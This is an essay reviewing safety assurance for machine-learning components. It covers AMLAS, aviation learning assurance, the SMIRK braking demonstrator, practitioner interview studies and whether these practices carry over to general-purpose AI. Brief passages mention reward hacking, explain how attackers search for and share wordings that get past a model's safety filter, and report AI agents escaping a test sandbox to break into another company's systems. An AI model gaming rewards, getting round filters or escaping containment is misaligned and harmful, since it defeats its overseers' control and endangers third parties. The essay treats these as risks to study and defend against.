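Each of these stages produces an argument, and together these arguments form the component's safety case. If a requirement is not met, the team goes back to an earlier stage. AMLAS assumes the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves them to be justified in the wider safety case, so a team can complete all six stages without noticing a hazard that the hazard workshop overlooked.

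AMLAS was originally designed for supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, a program has no fixed set of labelled examples. It tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and learns to choose those that earn the most reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this kind of learning. In the third stage of the adapted method, the team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan that the developers do not see. Most requirements apply to whole sequences of actions, because a single turn of the wheel is rarely safe or unsafe by itself. Testers also look for reward hacking, where the program earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not want.

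Imrie and colleagues use the example of a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its destination in at least 60 percent of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10 percent, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It succeeded in 60.2 percent of 1,000 internal trials and in 60.8 percent of the verification team's 500 random trials, where it spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. The team then started the vehicle close to the obstacle 250 times. Success fell to 57.6 percent and the time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so Imrie and colleagues advised returning to the third stage.

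The deliberate search for failures worked, since it stopped a vehicle that had passed every earlier test. But those earlier passes were weaker evidence than they seemed. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59 percent would score 60.2 percent or better about one time in five, and many missions could exceed the limit of 20 steps even with an average of 15.5. The formulas for the model-checking software also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed, they require a collision in at least 60 percent of missions. This is probably only an error in the printed text, because the reported results make sense only with the codes the right way round, but an independent reader should catch such errors.

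### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators put more weight on the development process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its process for machine learning "learning assurance" and, in its 2024 concept paper, draws it as a W instead of a V. The first half of the W covers data, training and verification of the trained model. In the second half, engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because conversion can change its outputs, for example by rounding its parameters. SMIRK would need this step too, because it runs in Python and Borg and colleagues expect a real car to need another programming language. Their test results would not automatically apply to the new program.

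Following EASA's guidance or AMLAS involves much the same work on data, training and verification, but EASA sets objectives for the applicant to meet, while a team using AMLAS has to argue that its own evidence is sufficient. A list of objectives is easier to audit, though an argument can suit an unusual system better. Relying on an argument also makes it easier for the team to persuade itself of a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support.

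The aviation rules were still unfinished in late 2025. That November, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still drafting the detailed industry standard, ARP6983, which starts with models that learn from labelled data and stay fixed in service.

A process standard works best when engineers know which steps prevent which failures. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues) reports on a 2024 seminar where specialists from aviation, the car industry and machine learning discussed this problem. Engineers have validated theories of how hardware and ordinary software fail, so they know what to control and test, but the participants saw no such theory for learned components. They recommended using these components first where a failure does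 little harm, and learning from the experience.

### The case for SMIRK, from hazard to test result

Borg and colleagues published SMIRK's requirements, images and test results, so outsiders can check its safety case in unusual detail. Its top claim is that the learned component meets its safety requirements inside the ODD. The developers derived one safety requirement from each of the two hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking, and set numerical targets so that both requirements could be tested.

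Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data specification. The independent verification engineers then tested the model on 208,884 new images of a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids.

| Requirement | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies at least 93% within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
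| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% (fails) | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences | 0.13% | 2.3% (fails) |

Neither version of SMIRK meets all four requirements. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with its monitor meets them all, because their results tables allow two or more misses in 3 percent of sequences instead of the 1 percent in their written requirement.

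The monitor fixes ghost braking but causes more missed pedestrians. Within 80 metres, it cut false detections from 330 to 23, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections, which raised the number of misses from 210 to 2,972. According to the published tables, all 2,762 were within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker. He appears in about a third of the images, so the monitor wrongly rejected roughly 8 percent of his images at that range. That is over the 7 percent limit, which SMIRK meets only on average. This is probably because his clothes look unlike the office and casual clothes in the training images. Borg and colleagues identified children as the most troublesome group, but the component met its targets for them.

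SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object that the monitor has rejected once. If the monitor wrongly rejects a pedestrian, SMIRK may therefore not brake for that person for the rest of the approach.

In the driving tests, SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for the simple shapes. It still hit the pedestrian twice. In one case, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its original speed of 16 metres per second. Both collisions count as passes because the test only required SMIRK to start braking. The construction worker appeared in only four scenarios, too few to reveal a problem that affects 8 percent of his close images.

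The argument is weakest where it connects the hazards to the numerical targets. The 93 percent comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and earlier research inspired the limits on misses and false detections. The developers checked that the 93 percent was workable for SMIRK, but they did not start from a tolerable rate of collisions and work out how many misses that rate allows. Even perfect results would therefore not show that the remaining risk is tolerable.

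The data leave other gaps:

- Nothing appears in the simulator unless a programmer adds it, so the evidence on ghost braking comes from a handful of plain shapes.
- Every simulated pedestrian has the same radar signature.
- The monitor works only beyond 10 metres, because at closer range it could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person.
- Children make up 12.5 percent of the complete data set, close to their 12 percent share of pedestrian deaths in Sweden, but the detector learned from no images of children at all.

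### Writing a case for a decision already made

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after decades of service and treated the safety case largely as paperwork. BAE Systems had left around 40 percent of the hazards open, and the independent adviser did not block the work.

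Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage this kind of failure because an engineer who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

Independent assessment helps only if the assessor's task is to try to prove the system unsafe. SMIRK's verification engineers, who had not developed the model, checked it against the stated requirements and passed it. An assessor trying to prove SMIRK unsafe would have asked which pedestrians the monitor rejects, and could have found the answer in the published tables in a few minutes. If the team had also recorded, before testing, which result would refute each claim, the difference between 1 and 3 percent would have been hard to overlook.

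Fear of legal liability discourages this openness. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, even for a demonstrator that runs only in a simulator. The project removed most traces of which partner had done what, and the developers accept that this weakens their work. The pressure to keep unfavourable results private would be much stronger for a product on real roads.

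Other approval methods can fail in the same way, as Boeing's hazard assessment for the 737 MAX did. A written argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. The bias is a good reason to publish safety cases and pay people to look for flaws in them, but it does little to justify going back to checklists.

### Surprises that nobody can test for

Before release, even a hostile assessor cannot check whether the unexpected inputs a novelty detector will meet in use will resemble the objects developers tested it on. SMIRK's monitor rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification images, but its developers could not have predicted from those results that it would also reject a man in work clothes.

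Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, tries to reduce how much a team has to take on trust. In his account, a cause such as a gap in the training data leaves the trained model with an insufficiency. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, then turn the insufficiency into an error, which becomes a system failure if no later check catches it.

For SMIRK's construction worker, the cause is probably the narrow range of clothes in the training images, and the insufficiency is that the monitor treats work clothes as abnormal. The trigger is a worker within 50 metres, the error is a rejected detection, and the failure is that the car does not brake.

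Burton sorts the evidence into four categories that match these steps:

- direct measurements of how often the whole learned system fails
- tests for particular weaknesses in the model, such as errors that come in long runs
- measurements of how many errors the checks in operation catch
- design measures that remove causes, such as better training data or a narrower ODD

The categories are useful because a check may catch some kinds of error much better than others. If *r* is the rate of one kind of error and *d* is the share of those errors that later checks catch, the rate of failures that remain is

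remaining rate = Σ *r* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose a camera misses 1 percent of pedestrians because of glare and 0.5 percent because they are lying down. The radar catches 99 percent of the glare misses but only 90 percent of the people lying down. Both sensors therefore miss 0.01 percent of pedestrians in the glare cases and 0.05 percent in the lying-down cases. Glare causes twice as many camera errors, but people lying down account for five times as many misses by the whole system, so the team should work on that problem first.

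This calculation also leaves out the misses that a monitor adds. SMIRK's monitor caught 93 percent of the false detections within 80 metres, which looks excellent by this measure, but it also added thousands of misses. Teams can see both effects only by directly measuring the detector and monitor together, which is why Burton wants them to combine the categories.

The step from the evidence to the claim is still what he calls a "leap of faith", which he tries to make as small as possible. His pedestrian example lists causes and countermeasures but contains no measurements, and no analysis can include a cause that nobody has thought of. The model is most convincing as a tool for use after release, when engineers can trace a surprise back to the step where their reasoning went wrong and then look for other claims that relied on the same mistake.

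### Keeping the argument current

After retraining, the safety argument may still be valid, but its evidence describes a model that is no longer in use. If SMIRK's developers added construction workers to the training images, the hazard workshop and the ODD would still apply, but the developers would have to set the confidence threshold again and repeat the model tests and driving tests. They would also need new verification images, since construction workers would no longer be unfamiliar to the model. Verification images also become less useful each time the developers adjust the model in response to the results, even if they never train on those images.

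Participants in a seminar organised by Troubitsyna and colleagues discussed dynamic safety cases, which teams update throughout a product's life. Software could show which claims depend on an outdated test, so that engineers repeat only what they need to. But specialists disagree about what a safety case is. Some treat it as a model that a computer can evaluate, others mainly as a document for people to read, and there is no standard structure for tools to work with.

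The participants also discussed how some companies build up a driving record. A company drives many miles with a safety driver, assumes that the car will do as well alone, then removes the driver and keeps adding miles to the total. A single crash undermines the statistics, and the company may then argue that the crash does not count or that the next software version has fixed the problem.

The proposed alternative starts from the safety case and updates it with Bayes' rule. Suppose an assessor reads a strong case and concludes that the car is 90 percent likely to have one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, with a 10 percent chance that an overlooked flaw makes it one in 10,000. With the flaw, the chance of 10,000 hours without a failure is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Without it, the chance is about 0.999. After a clean run of that length, the probability of a flaw is

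(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.999) ≈ 0.04

So the clean run lowers the probability the assessor assigns to a flaw from 10 percent to 4 percent. If the car had one dangerous failure in those hours, that probability would rise to about 98 percent.

The result depends heavily on the initial 10 percent, which is a judgement about how good the safety case is, and a biased team will choose a smaller number. The calculation also covers only one version of the software, so a company that retrains the detector after a crash cannot apply the earlier 4 percent to the new version.

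## What happens when safety engineers and machine learning developers work together?

After a company retrains a detector, the developer and the safety engineer have to decide together which claims in the detector's safety case still hold, because the developer knows what changed in the training images and the safety engineer knows which claims depended on those images. Nobody has measured how often such decisions go wrong. Almost all the evidence about joint work comes from interviews with practitioners about their problems.

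Six interview studies cover about 125 people in total. They are good at showing how a problem arises but cannot show how common it is, and none compares accident rates. Four of the six come from researchers in Gothenburg, the centre of Sweden's car industry, so the same companies may appear more than once.

### Deciding what the training data should contain

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on safety-critical machine learning. Eight came from five companies, whose products include cars, telephone networks and industrial cameras, and two were academics with industry experience. The researchers identified 17 problems from the interviews.

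Many of these problems began with a vague sentence in a requirements document. One interviewee had a requirement that images should contain a road, but it didn't specify what kind of road. Another had to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and did not know what that meant. A third asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Six of the ten interviewees said they lacked requirements for the variety of the data or criteria for when a data set was complete. Their teams often chose images by unwritten habit.

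Completeness is hard to define because the team must judge which conditions to include. Suppose the team for the pedestrian-braking car lists four kinds of weather, three levels of light, five distances and ten kinds of pedestrian. That makes 600 combinations, or 60,000 images at 100 images each. Adding ten kinds of clothing raises the total to 600,000 images, but the team cannot tell from these numbers whether clothing matters. It did for SMIRK, whose monitor often rejected a man in unfamiliar work clothes.

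Researchers heard about the same difficulty in group interviews with 19 driving automation specialists at five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. The specialists could often work out how accurate a system had to be, but not how precisely people had to draw the boxes around pedestrians in the training images. Even after measuring an image's sharpness exactly, one could not predict how it would affect a detector. Clients sometimes sent well-written accuracy targets along with images that made the targets impossible to meet. The specialists largely agreed with each other, though people in a group interview may hesitate to contradict a colleague.

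The usual proposal is for safety engineers and developers to write the data requirements together. The National Academies describe engineers analysing the ODD to decide what should vary in the images, and studying a first batch to see what does. If the first thousand images from rainy streets contain no umbrellas, for example, the team can ask whether an umbrella might hide a pedestrian's head from the detector. The resulting requirement should give the conditions, the minimum number of images, the rule for labelling doubtful cases and the safety requirement it supports.

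Nobody has compared teams in which safety engineers and machine learning developers work together with teams in which they don't. SMIRK's developers had their data specification reviewed, but the training images still lacked examples of work clothes. Jointly written requirements can therefore be incomplete, although an outsider can at least check a written list.

Five of the ten people whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed had trouble deciding what a runtime monitor should measure and where to set the limit. One interviewee could see only a model's inputs and outputs because the supplier would not reveal the rest. A car maker in that position cannot build a monitor that uses the model's internal values. Others worried that a monitor would need too much of the car's limited computing power, or that companies would rely on the monitor for all safety and set no safety requirements for the model.

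Heyn and colleagues recommend reducing secrecy between suppliers and customers, and setting safety requirements for both the model and the monitor. These suggestions are sensible, but they come from a small sample. The companies' contact persons proposed the interviewees, and one interviewee supplied seven of the 15 quotations in the results.

### Handing a model over

A clear specification can still be lost in the handover from the people who train the model to the people who build the product. The largest of the six studies is *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), with 45 interviewees from 28 organisations. It covers commercial and government products in general, not safety specifically. The researchers mapped who was responsible for what in each organisation, compared the problems with those in earlier papers, and sent a draft to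 the interviewees. Ten replied, and all broadly agreed with it.

In 13 of the organisations, developers trained a model first and then built a product around it. In another 13, the product came first. Both orders caused trouble. When the product came first, people who knew little about machine learning made promises on the developers' behalf. One project manager wanted to claim that a product would have no false positives. When the model came first, developers might receive data and an instruction to predict something accurately, with no explanation of what the prediction was for, so they could not know which errors were dangerous.

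The two groups also use the same words differently. Data scientists may call a model's accuracy its "performance", while many software engineers take the word to mean speed. A braking system needs both, and everyone in a meeting can agree that the detector's performance is good when nobody has checked how long it takes to produce an answer. At 50 km/h, a half-second delay adds about seven metres to the stopping distance.

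The most important finding for safety is that product teams in several organisations had not planned to test the whole system with the model in it. Several model teams also told Nahar and colleagues that their responsibility ended when they delivered a model they had tested for accuracy. Some companies passed system testing to an existing quality department that had never tested machine learning. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data from their products in use, so most of the others would probably learn about distribution shift from complaints.

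The researchers recommend including data scientists in the first discussions of requirements, writing down who is responsible for each interface, and making the product team responsible for testing the complete system. The two organisations that developed the model and product in parallel reported fewer problems. This is encouraging, but there were only two, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The sample also included few managers and no clients, the people developers blamed for unrealistic promises.

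### Keeping test data independent

Even a team that tests carefully can get a misleading result if its test images resemble its training images too closely, a problem developers call data leakage. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people at one car maker about it. Two designed systems, six prepared data or built and tested models, and two verified the finished functions.

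The most common cause was a random split. One developer had pooled the images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70 percent to the training set and 30 percent to the test set. This is standard practice for unrelated photographs, but a car's camera records long sequences. If it takes ten images a second, each test image has near-copies taken a tenth of a second before and after it. The chance that both are also in the test set is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, so the other 91 percent of test images have at least one near-copy in the training set. A detector could do well on such a test by memorizing particular streets and coats.

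Splitting the data by whole drives removes these near-copies, but may not be enough. One team found that it had recordings of the same place from cars going in opposite directions, and the images looked different. A program that compares images might miss this overlap, but a check of the GPS positions would find it.

All six people who worked directly with data and models had encountered leakage, some of them only in personal or academic projects. The designers and verification engineers said they never had, perhaps because developers caught the leaks before anyone else saw the results. Those who had encountered leakage at work said it was found in pilot projects, long before production. But other leaks may have gone unnoticed and so unreported. The verification engineers, who might be expected to catch leaks, mainly considered whether test data covered enough scenarios.

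Independence and coverage can conflict in test data. If a team trains its detector on streets in Gothenburg and tests it in Madrid, the images will be independent, but the detector may fail for reasons that do not matter to drivers in Gothenburg. Testing on the same Gothenburg streets used for training covers the right scenarios but gives too high a score. The team needs new streets in the same kind of town, so the people who choose the scenarios and the people who split the data have to plan together.

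The interviewees suggested keeping a fixed evaluation set from places that never appear in training, and checking new images for similarity before adding them to either set. Some already checked by grouping images by location or by using a general image model to find pictures with similar content. Others suspected a leak only when a score looked too good to be true, which works for large leaks but probably not for small ones. Babu and colleagues did not measure how many leaks these methods catch.

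A company could easily measure how well the check works by copying 100 training images into a test set, cropping or brightening them slightly, and counting how many the check finds. If it finds 95, the team knows roughly how well the check detects copies of that kind, but still knows little about how well it detects two recordings of the same street in different seasons.

### Two ways to look for hazards

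Safety engineers would like developers to look for hazards before training a model. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked 30 practitioners at six technology companies for their first reactions to two established methods for finding hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts work through the parts of a system to find how each could fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the harm and work out how the people and machines in control could let it happen.

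In an FMEA, engineers list what each part should do and how it could fail to do it. For each failure, they write down the effect, the cause and any existing check that might catch it. They then score its severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. The scores below are invented examples for the braking car.

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
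|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing | 10 | 3 | 8 | 240 |
| Detector reports a pedestrian who is not there | 8 | 4 | 5 | 160 |
| Camera stops sending images | 9 | 2 | 1 | 18 |

The team would start with the missed pedestrian, perhaps by collecting more images of dark clothing, and score it again afterwards. The dead camera gets a low number because a simple program can detect it at once. Rismani and colleagues' summary of the method reverses the third scale, giving 10 to the failures that are easiest to detect. Following that literally would give extra priority to the failures that matter least.

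Even with the scales the right way round, multiplying the scores can rank a frequent nuisance above a rare but fatal failure. The fatal failure might score 10 × 1 × 5 = 50, while the nuisance scores 3 × 6 × 5 = 90. Engineers should therefore give the severity score priority over the product. FMEA also works best when something specific has failed, but many accidents with learned components happen when nothing has broken.

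STPA was designed for such accidents. It has four steps:

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, such as the death of a pedestrian, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. It draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. In the braking car, the software commands the brakes and gets information from the camera and radar, while the driver can overrule it.
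3. It goes through each command and asks when giving it, not giving it or giving it at the wrong time would be dangerous. Failing to brake for a person is dangerous, as is braking hard with a lorry close behind.
4. It works out how each of these could come about. The software might not brake because the monitor rejected a correct detection. The driver might not brake either, after months of watching the car do it.

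The control structure can also include the company. When a manager approves a new detector, the approval is a command and the test report is the feedback. If the report contains only the average score, the manager could approve a detector that misses one construction worker in ten. An FMEA of the car would probably not include this problem, because no component has failed and the manager has followed the procedure. An STPA can include it, and the remedy is to change the report. However, STPA has no equivalent of the risk priority number, so a team that finds 200 dangerous commands needs another way to decide which to address first.

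The interviewees told Rismani and colleagues that the two methods could give their work a useful structure, but they saw serious difficulties in fitting them into the industry's fast pace. These were first impressions, as the participants did not carry out either analysis during the study. Only two of the 30 were engineers. The others were researchers, advisers and managers, and all of them worked on social and ethical risks, such as unfair decisions, which are harder to define than a collision.

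An earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, which Rismani and colleagues cite, covers incentives in more detail. Based on eight interviews, it found that teams had little incentive to analyse hazards, that the industry moved quickly, and that people underestimated the work needed to make a system robust. A developer who spends two weeks on an STPA has less to show for it than one who spends them raising a test score, because the STPA produces a list of accidents that may never happen, and that won't happen if the analysis succeeds. The obvious remedy is to put hazard analysis in the schedule and count it when deciding promotions, but neither study tested this.

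### Trying to follow PAS 8800 in short cycles

The car industry already has formal requirements for much of this work in PAS 8800, ISO's specification for AI in road vehicles. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) wanted to know whether companies use it. They wrote their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, at Chalmers University of Technology in partnership with IBM. They held 12 interviews with industry professionals and researchers, drew up practical guidance, and evaluated it in six more interviews.

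Some interviewees knew the specification, but most of their organisations had no formal way of following it. This is weak evidence that companies are ignoring it, because ISO had published it only in December 2024 and a car takes years to develop.

The reported conflict with agile development will probably last longer. Agile teams work in short cycles and change their plans as they learn. Many use continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD), in which software automatically builds, tests and delivers each small change. Companies often check whether a product follows a safety standard only when most of the work is finished. If the check shows that the training images contain too few children, the team has to collect more, retrain the detector and repeat its tests. Interviewees said the mismatch between standards and real work made verification more burdensome and led to shortcuts.

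They found the problems throughout development, so a single inspection at the end would not solve them. They also said that attention to safety has to start at the top of a company. A developer can suggest another week of tests, but usually cannot delay the launch to run them.

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld propose making the safety work part of every cycle. In one chart, they rate how important selected clauses of PAS 8800 are at each phase of MLOps, from 1 to 3. In another, they mark the stages where a person has to oversee the work and those where AI tools could help. The interviewees were interested in the tools but did not trust them enough to use them unsupervised, and they insisted on human involvement because a person has to be accountable.

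For the braking car, this would mean several small checkpoints. Suppose the team retrains its detector every two weeks, or 26 times a year, and a full safety assessment takes a month. The team cannot fully assess every version, but it could automatically check each one for overlap between the data sets and measure the miss rate in every group of pedestrians. A safety engineer would spend an hour reviewing any result that got worse and any change to the ODD or the labelling rules. Only the two or three versions a year that the company wants to put in cars would get the full assessment.

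This looks workable, and it would catch the missing children months earlier. But a team that has passed 25 small checks may treat the full assessment as a formality. The thesis cannot show how large that risk is, because it evaluated its charts by asking people's opinions, not by using them on a project. The first version of the MLOps chart also came from its authors' own judgement. Some participants were found through the authors' supervisors, and they may have been more interested in standards than most developers are.

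### Authority, reporting and education

A checkpoint does little good if the person responsible for it cannot stop anything. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recommends dedicated safety roles at a high level of the organisation, and that companies accept and reward "curmudgeons", its term for people who criticise everything. ISO 26262 already requires an independent assessor for functions at the highest automotive grade, but the assessor can recommend rejection, which is weaker than being able to stop the release.

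A safety engineer's reporting line and authority over releases determine who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a new detector misses 8 percent of construction workers at close range, the limit is 7 percent, and the product manager wants to release it on Friday. If the safety engineer reports to the product manager, she has to persuade her own boss to miss the deadline. If she reports to the chief executive and the release needs her signature, the product manager has to persuade her to sign, even though the evidence about the detector is the same.

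The main objection to letting a safety engineer stop a release is that she suffers nothing from the delay, so she will stop too many. Delay can be dangerous if the detector already in the cars misses 12 percent of construction workers. She should therefore have to compare the new version with the one on the road and give her reasons in writing. A chief executive could still overrule her, but would have to sign the decision. None of the interview studies tested such an arrangement. Uber set up an independent safety department after its fatal crash, which shows that a technology company can create one, but not how many crashes such a department prevents.

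Incident reporting has better evidence behind it. Aviation has studied its failures and near misses for decades, although other improvements to aircraft over that time may also have made flying safer. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations examine themselves critically after near misses as well as accidents. Most of the organisations in the study by Nahar and colleagues could not do this properly because they collected no data from their products in use, so they would first need to start recording what those products did.

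Reports also make good teaching material. Several engineers told Babu and colleagues that they would teach new coworkers about leakage by showing them real cases and warning signs. Nahar and colleagues' interviewees suggested basic machine learning courses for clients and product teams, along with sessions to agree on vocabulary. The researchers also saw benefits where a manager understood both software engineering and machine learning.

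The National Academies go further and call for a new engineering discipline that draws on machine learning and systems engineering. Machine learning researchers would have to think about whole systems, and safety engineers would have to accept how learned components differ from others. A useful joint exercise might be for safety engineers to train a small detector and developers to carry out its hazard analysis, so that each group does the part of the work it usually criticises.

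No study in this group measured whether any of these remedies reduced accidents, or even dangerous errors. Accidents are too rare to use as the measure, but a large company could measure a more common outcome. It could teach STPA to ten of its twenty development teams, chosen at random, and a year later count the hazards that each team discovered only after training its model. If the ten trained teams had 15 late discoveries in total and the others had 40, the course would probably be worth its cost. The company would have to make sure that both groups searched equally hard for hazards, because teams that search less will report fewer late discoveries.

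### Can a company engineer its culture?

Some advocates of a safety culture for AI think these remedies depend on people caring about safety. They argue that audits help people who care to find what they have missed, but that otherwise audits and standards turn into box-ticking, as when car makers cheated on emissions tests. They admit that a safety culture will be hard to build in AI, because developers disagree about what the risks are and the people who create a risk are often not the ones who would suffer from it. Habits the field took from universities and start-ups also make it harder.

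Older industries reinforce their culture with routines such as checklists and drills, which suit known dangers. The advocates therefore propose routines that look for new dangers, including risk analysis early in development, audits, and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. The advocates also want leaders to commit publicly to safety and companies to hire people who care about it.

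Kroll and colleagues agree that culture matters, and they list permanent rush and a habit of suppressing bad news among the conditions that come before disasters. But they reject the belief that an organisation can solve safety by adding the right component, such as a better model, a benchmark or an audit. In their view, safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and technology, and takes continual work. They particularly criticise "rituals", meaning risk-reduction practices that nobody has shown to reduce risk.

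A culture programme can easily become such a ritual. A company can hold a training day, put up posters and survey its staff while leaving deadlines and bonuses unchanged. Someone who reports a problem the following week will still be blamed for delaying the launch.

Developers can also care about a risk and still miss it. Kroll and colleagues describe a machine learning system that selected patients in the United States for extra care, using their past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions because of inequalities in American healthcare, so the system underestimated their needs. The developers had been explicitly concerned about bias, but they needed someone to check what the cost figures measured, which might have happened in a good hazard analysis.

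Neither position has strong evidence. The claim that safety measures work only where people care can be as circular as blaming an accident on culture. Kroll and colleagues rely heavily on famous disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They argue that people knew about the dangers beforehand and did not act, but most known problems in large organisations never cause a disaster. Their own recommendations could also become rituals if a company appoints a senior safety officer and then ignores her.

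The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. Both want leaders to take part and audits to lead to changes. Joshua Kroll and Andrew Smart, who co-wrote *Unsafe at any AUC*, also worked on the study that offered FMEA and STPA to technology companies, so they evidently do not object to formal methods in themselves. The sides differ mostly over where to start. A company should begin with hiring and persuasion if attitudes drive behaviour, but if behaviour mostly follows deadlines and rewards, it should change those first and expect attitudes to follow.

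Starting with the rewards seems better, mainly because a company can check whether it has done so. It can count how many times safety staff objected to a release in the past year and how many of those objections changed the release, and it can look at what happened to the objectors' careers.

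## Does functional safety practice carry over to general-purpose AI models?

Developers of general-purpose AI models can adopt functional safety's rules on independent review and stopping work much more easily than its calculations. People can use a general-purpose AI model for many tasks that its developers did not specify in advance. The best-known kind is the large language model, which generates a chatbot's answers and can also run an agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser.

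Most of the evidence on combining the two cultures comes from physical machines. The National Academies committee used the word "safety" only for physical harm. It did not focus on "purely cyber systems" such as chatbots, although it acknowledged that their failure or misuse can cause harm. It considered language models as parts of physical systems and concluded that they fall short of safety standards. One reason is that engineers have found it virtually impossible to trace an output to its cause, because the models and their training data are so large.

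### What changes without a fixed function

SMIRK, the braking demonstrator, has one function, and its developers could state in a sentence when it should brake. The same language model may correct a school essay, answer a question about a drug dose and change the code of a payroll system. A hospital can write an ODD for its own use of the model, such as summarising notes that a doctor then checks, but the developer cannot write one for every customer, and customers can invent new uses at any time.

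Without an ODD, engineers also have no figure for exposure. The calculations for the braking car assumed one pedestrian in its path per 1,000 hours, but nobody has a stable figure for how often people will ask a chatbot about drug doses, or how often they will act on a wrong answer.

Many of the possible harms are not physical. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Much simpler systems have already done serious harm of this kind. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes how the Dutch authorities used a risk classification system to look for benefit fraud and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. Many of them fell into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. The ISO/IEC guide defines harm as damage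 to health, property or the environment, so a conventional hazard analysis might count the lost homes but overlook the false accusations.

Misuse changes the arithmetic. A brake hose bursts at a moment nobody chose, whereas a person who wants to misuse a model will search for requests that get past its safeguards. Suppose a filter lets through one in 100,000 dangerous requests picked at random, which would be within the SIL 4 band for a function that acts on demand. Someone with a program that tries 100,000 different wordings, each with an independent chance of success, will find at least one that works with a probability of

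1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^100,000 ≈ 0.63

Someone who finds wording that gets past the filter can reuse it and publish it. The filter then fails almost every time for everyone who copies the wording, so the original failure rate is a poor measure of the danger.

Developing the model can also be dangerous. SMIRK's braking errors in the simulator could not hurt anyone, but developers give language models real tools and computers during training and testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brundage and colleagues had pointed out six months earlier that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. After the incident, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become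 more capable.

### The case for transfer

Brundage and colleagues point out that company accounts, consumer products and food get stricter outside checks than AI does. They propose that independent auditors verify AI companies' safety claims, with access to confidential information such as training processes and records of decisions. Companies already give confidential access, under carefully controlled terms, to financial auditors and to testers who try to break into their networks.

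The audits would cover the whole organisation, including how it uses its models internally. Each result would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from level 1, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to level 4, where they can rule out that it has deceived them about anything important. The proposal recommends level 1, the best of current practice, for advanced AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

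These levels resemble SILs in name only. A SIL limits how often a safety function may fail, while an assurance level describes how much confidence an audit deserves, so an auditor could conclude with level 4 assurance that a company is unsafe.

An audit result may also become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with stated conditions and to lapse when they no longer hold. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test or certify products, such as METR and UL Solutions, which would probably get more work if companies took this advice. However, Boeing's self-certification of the 737 MAX is independent evidence of the danger of going without outside checks.

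Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, applies Nancy Leveson's lessons about software to AI. He argues that safety depends on the whole system of people, institutions and software. Whoever or whatever controls a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and an adequate understanding of it.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices. The goal is to pay only genuine ones, so a clerk must be able to block payments, see what each one is for, and know the agent's typical mistakes. If the agent pays 5,000 invoices a day and each takes a minute to check, the clerk would need 83 hours a day to check them all. An engineer can find this flaw without understanding any of the model's parameters, which is why the method transfers well.

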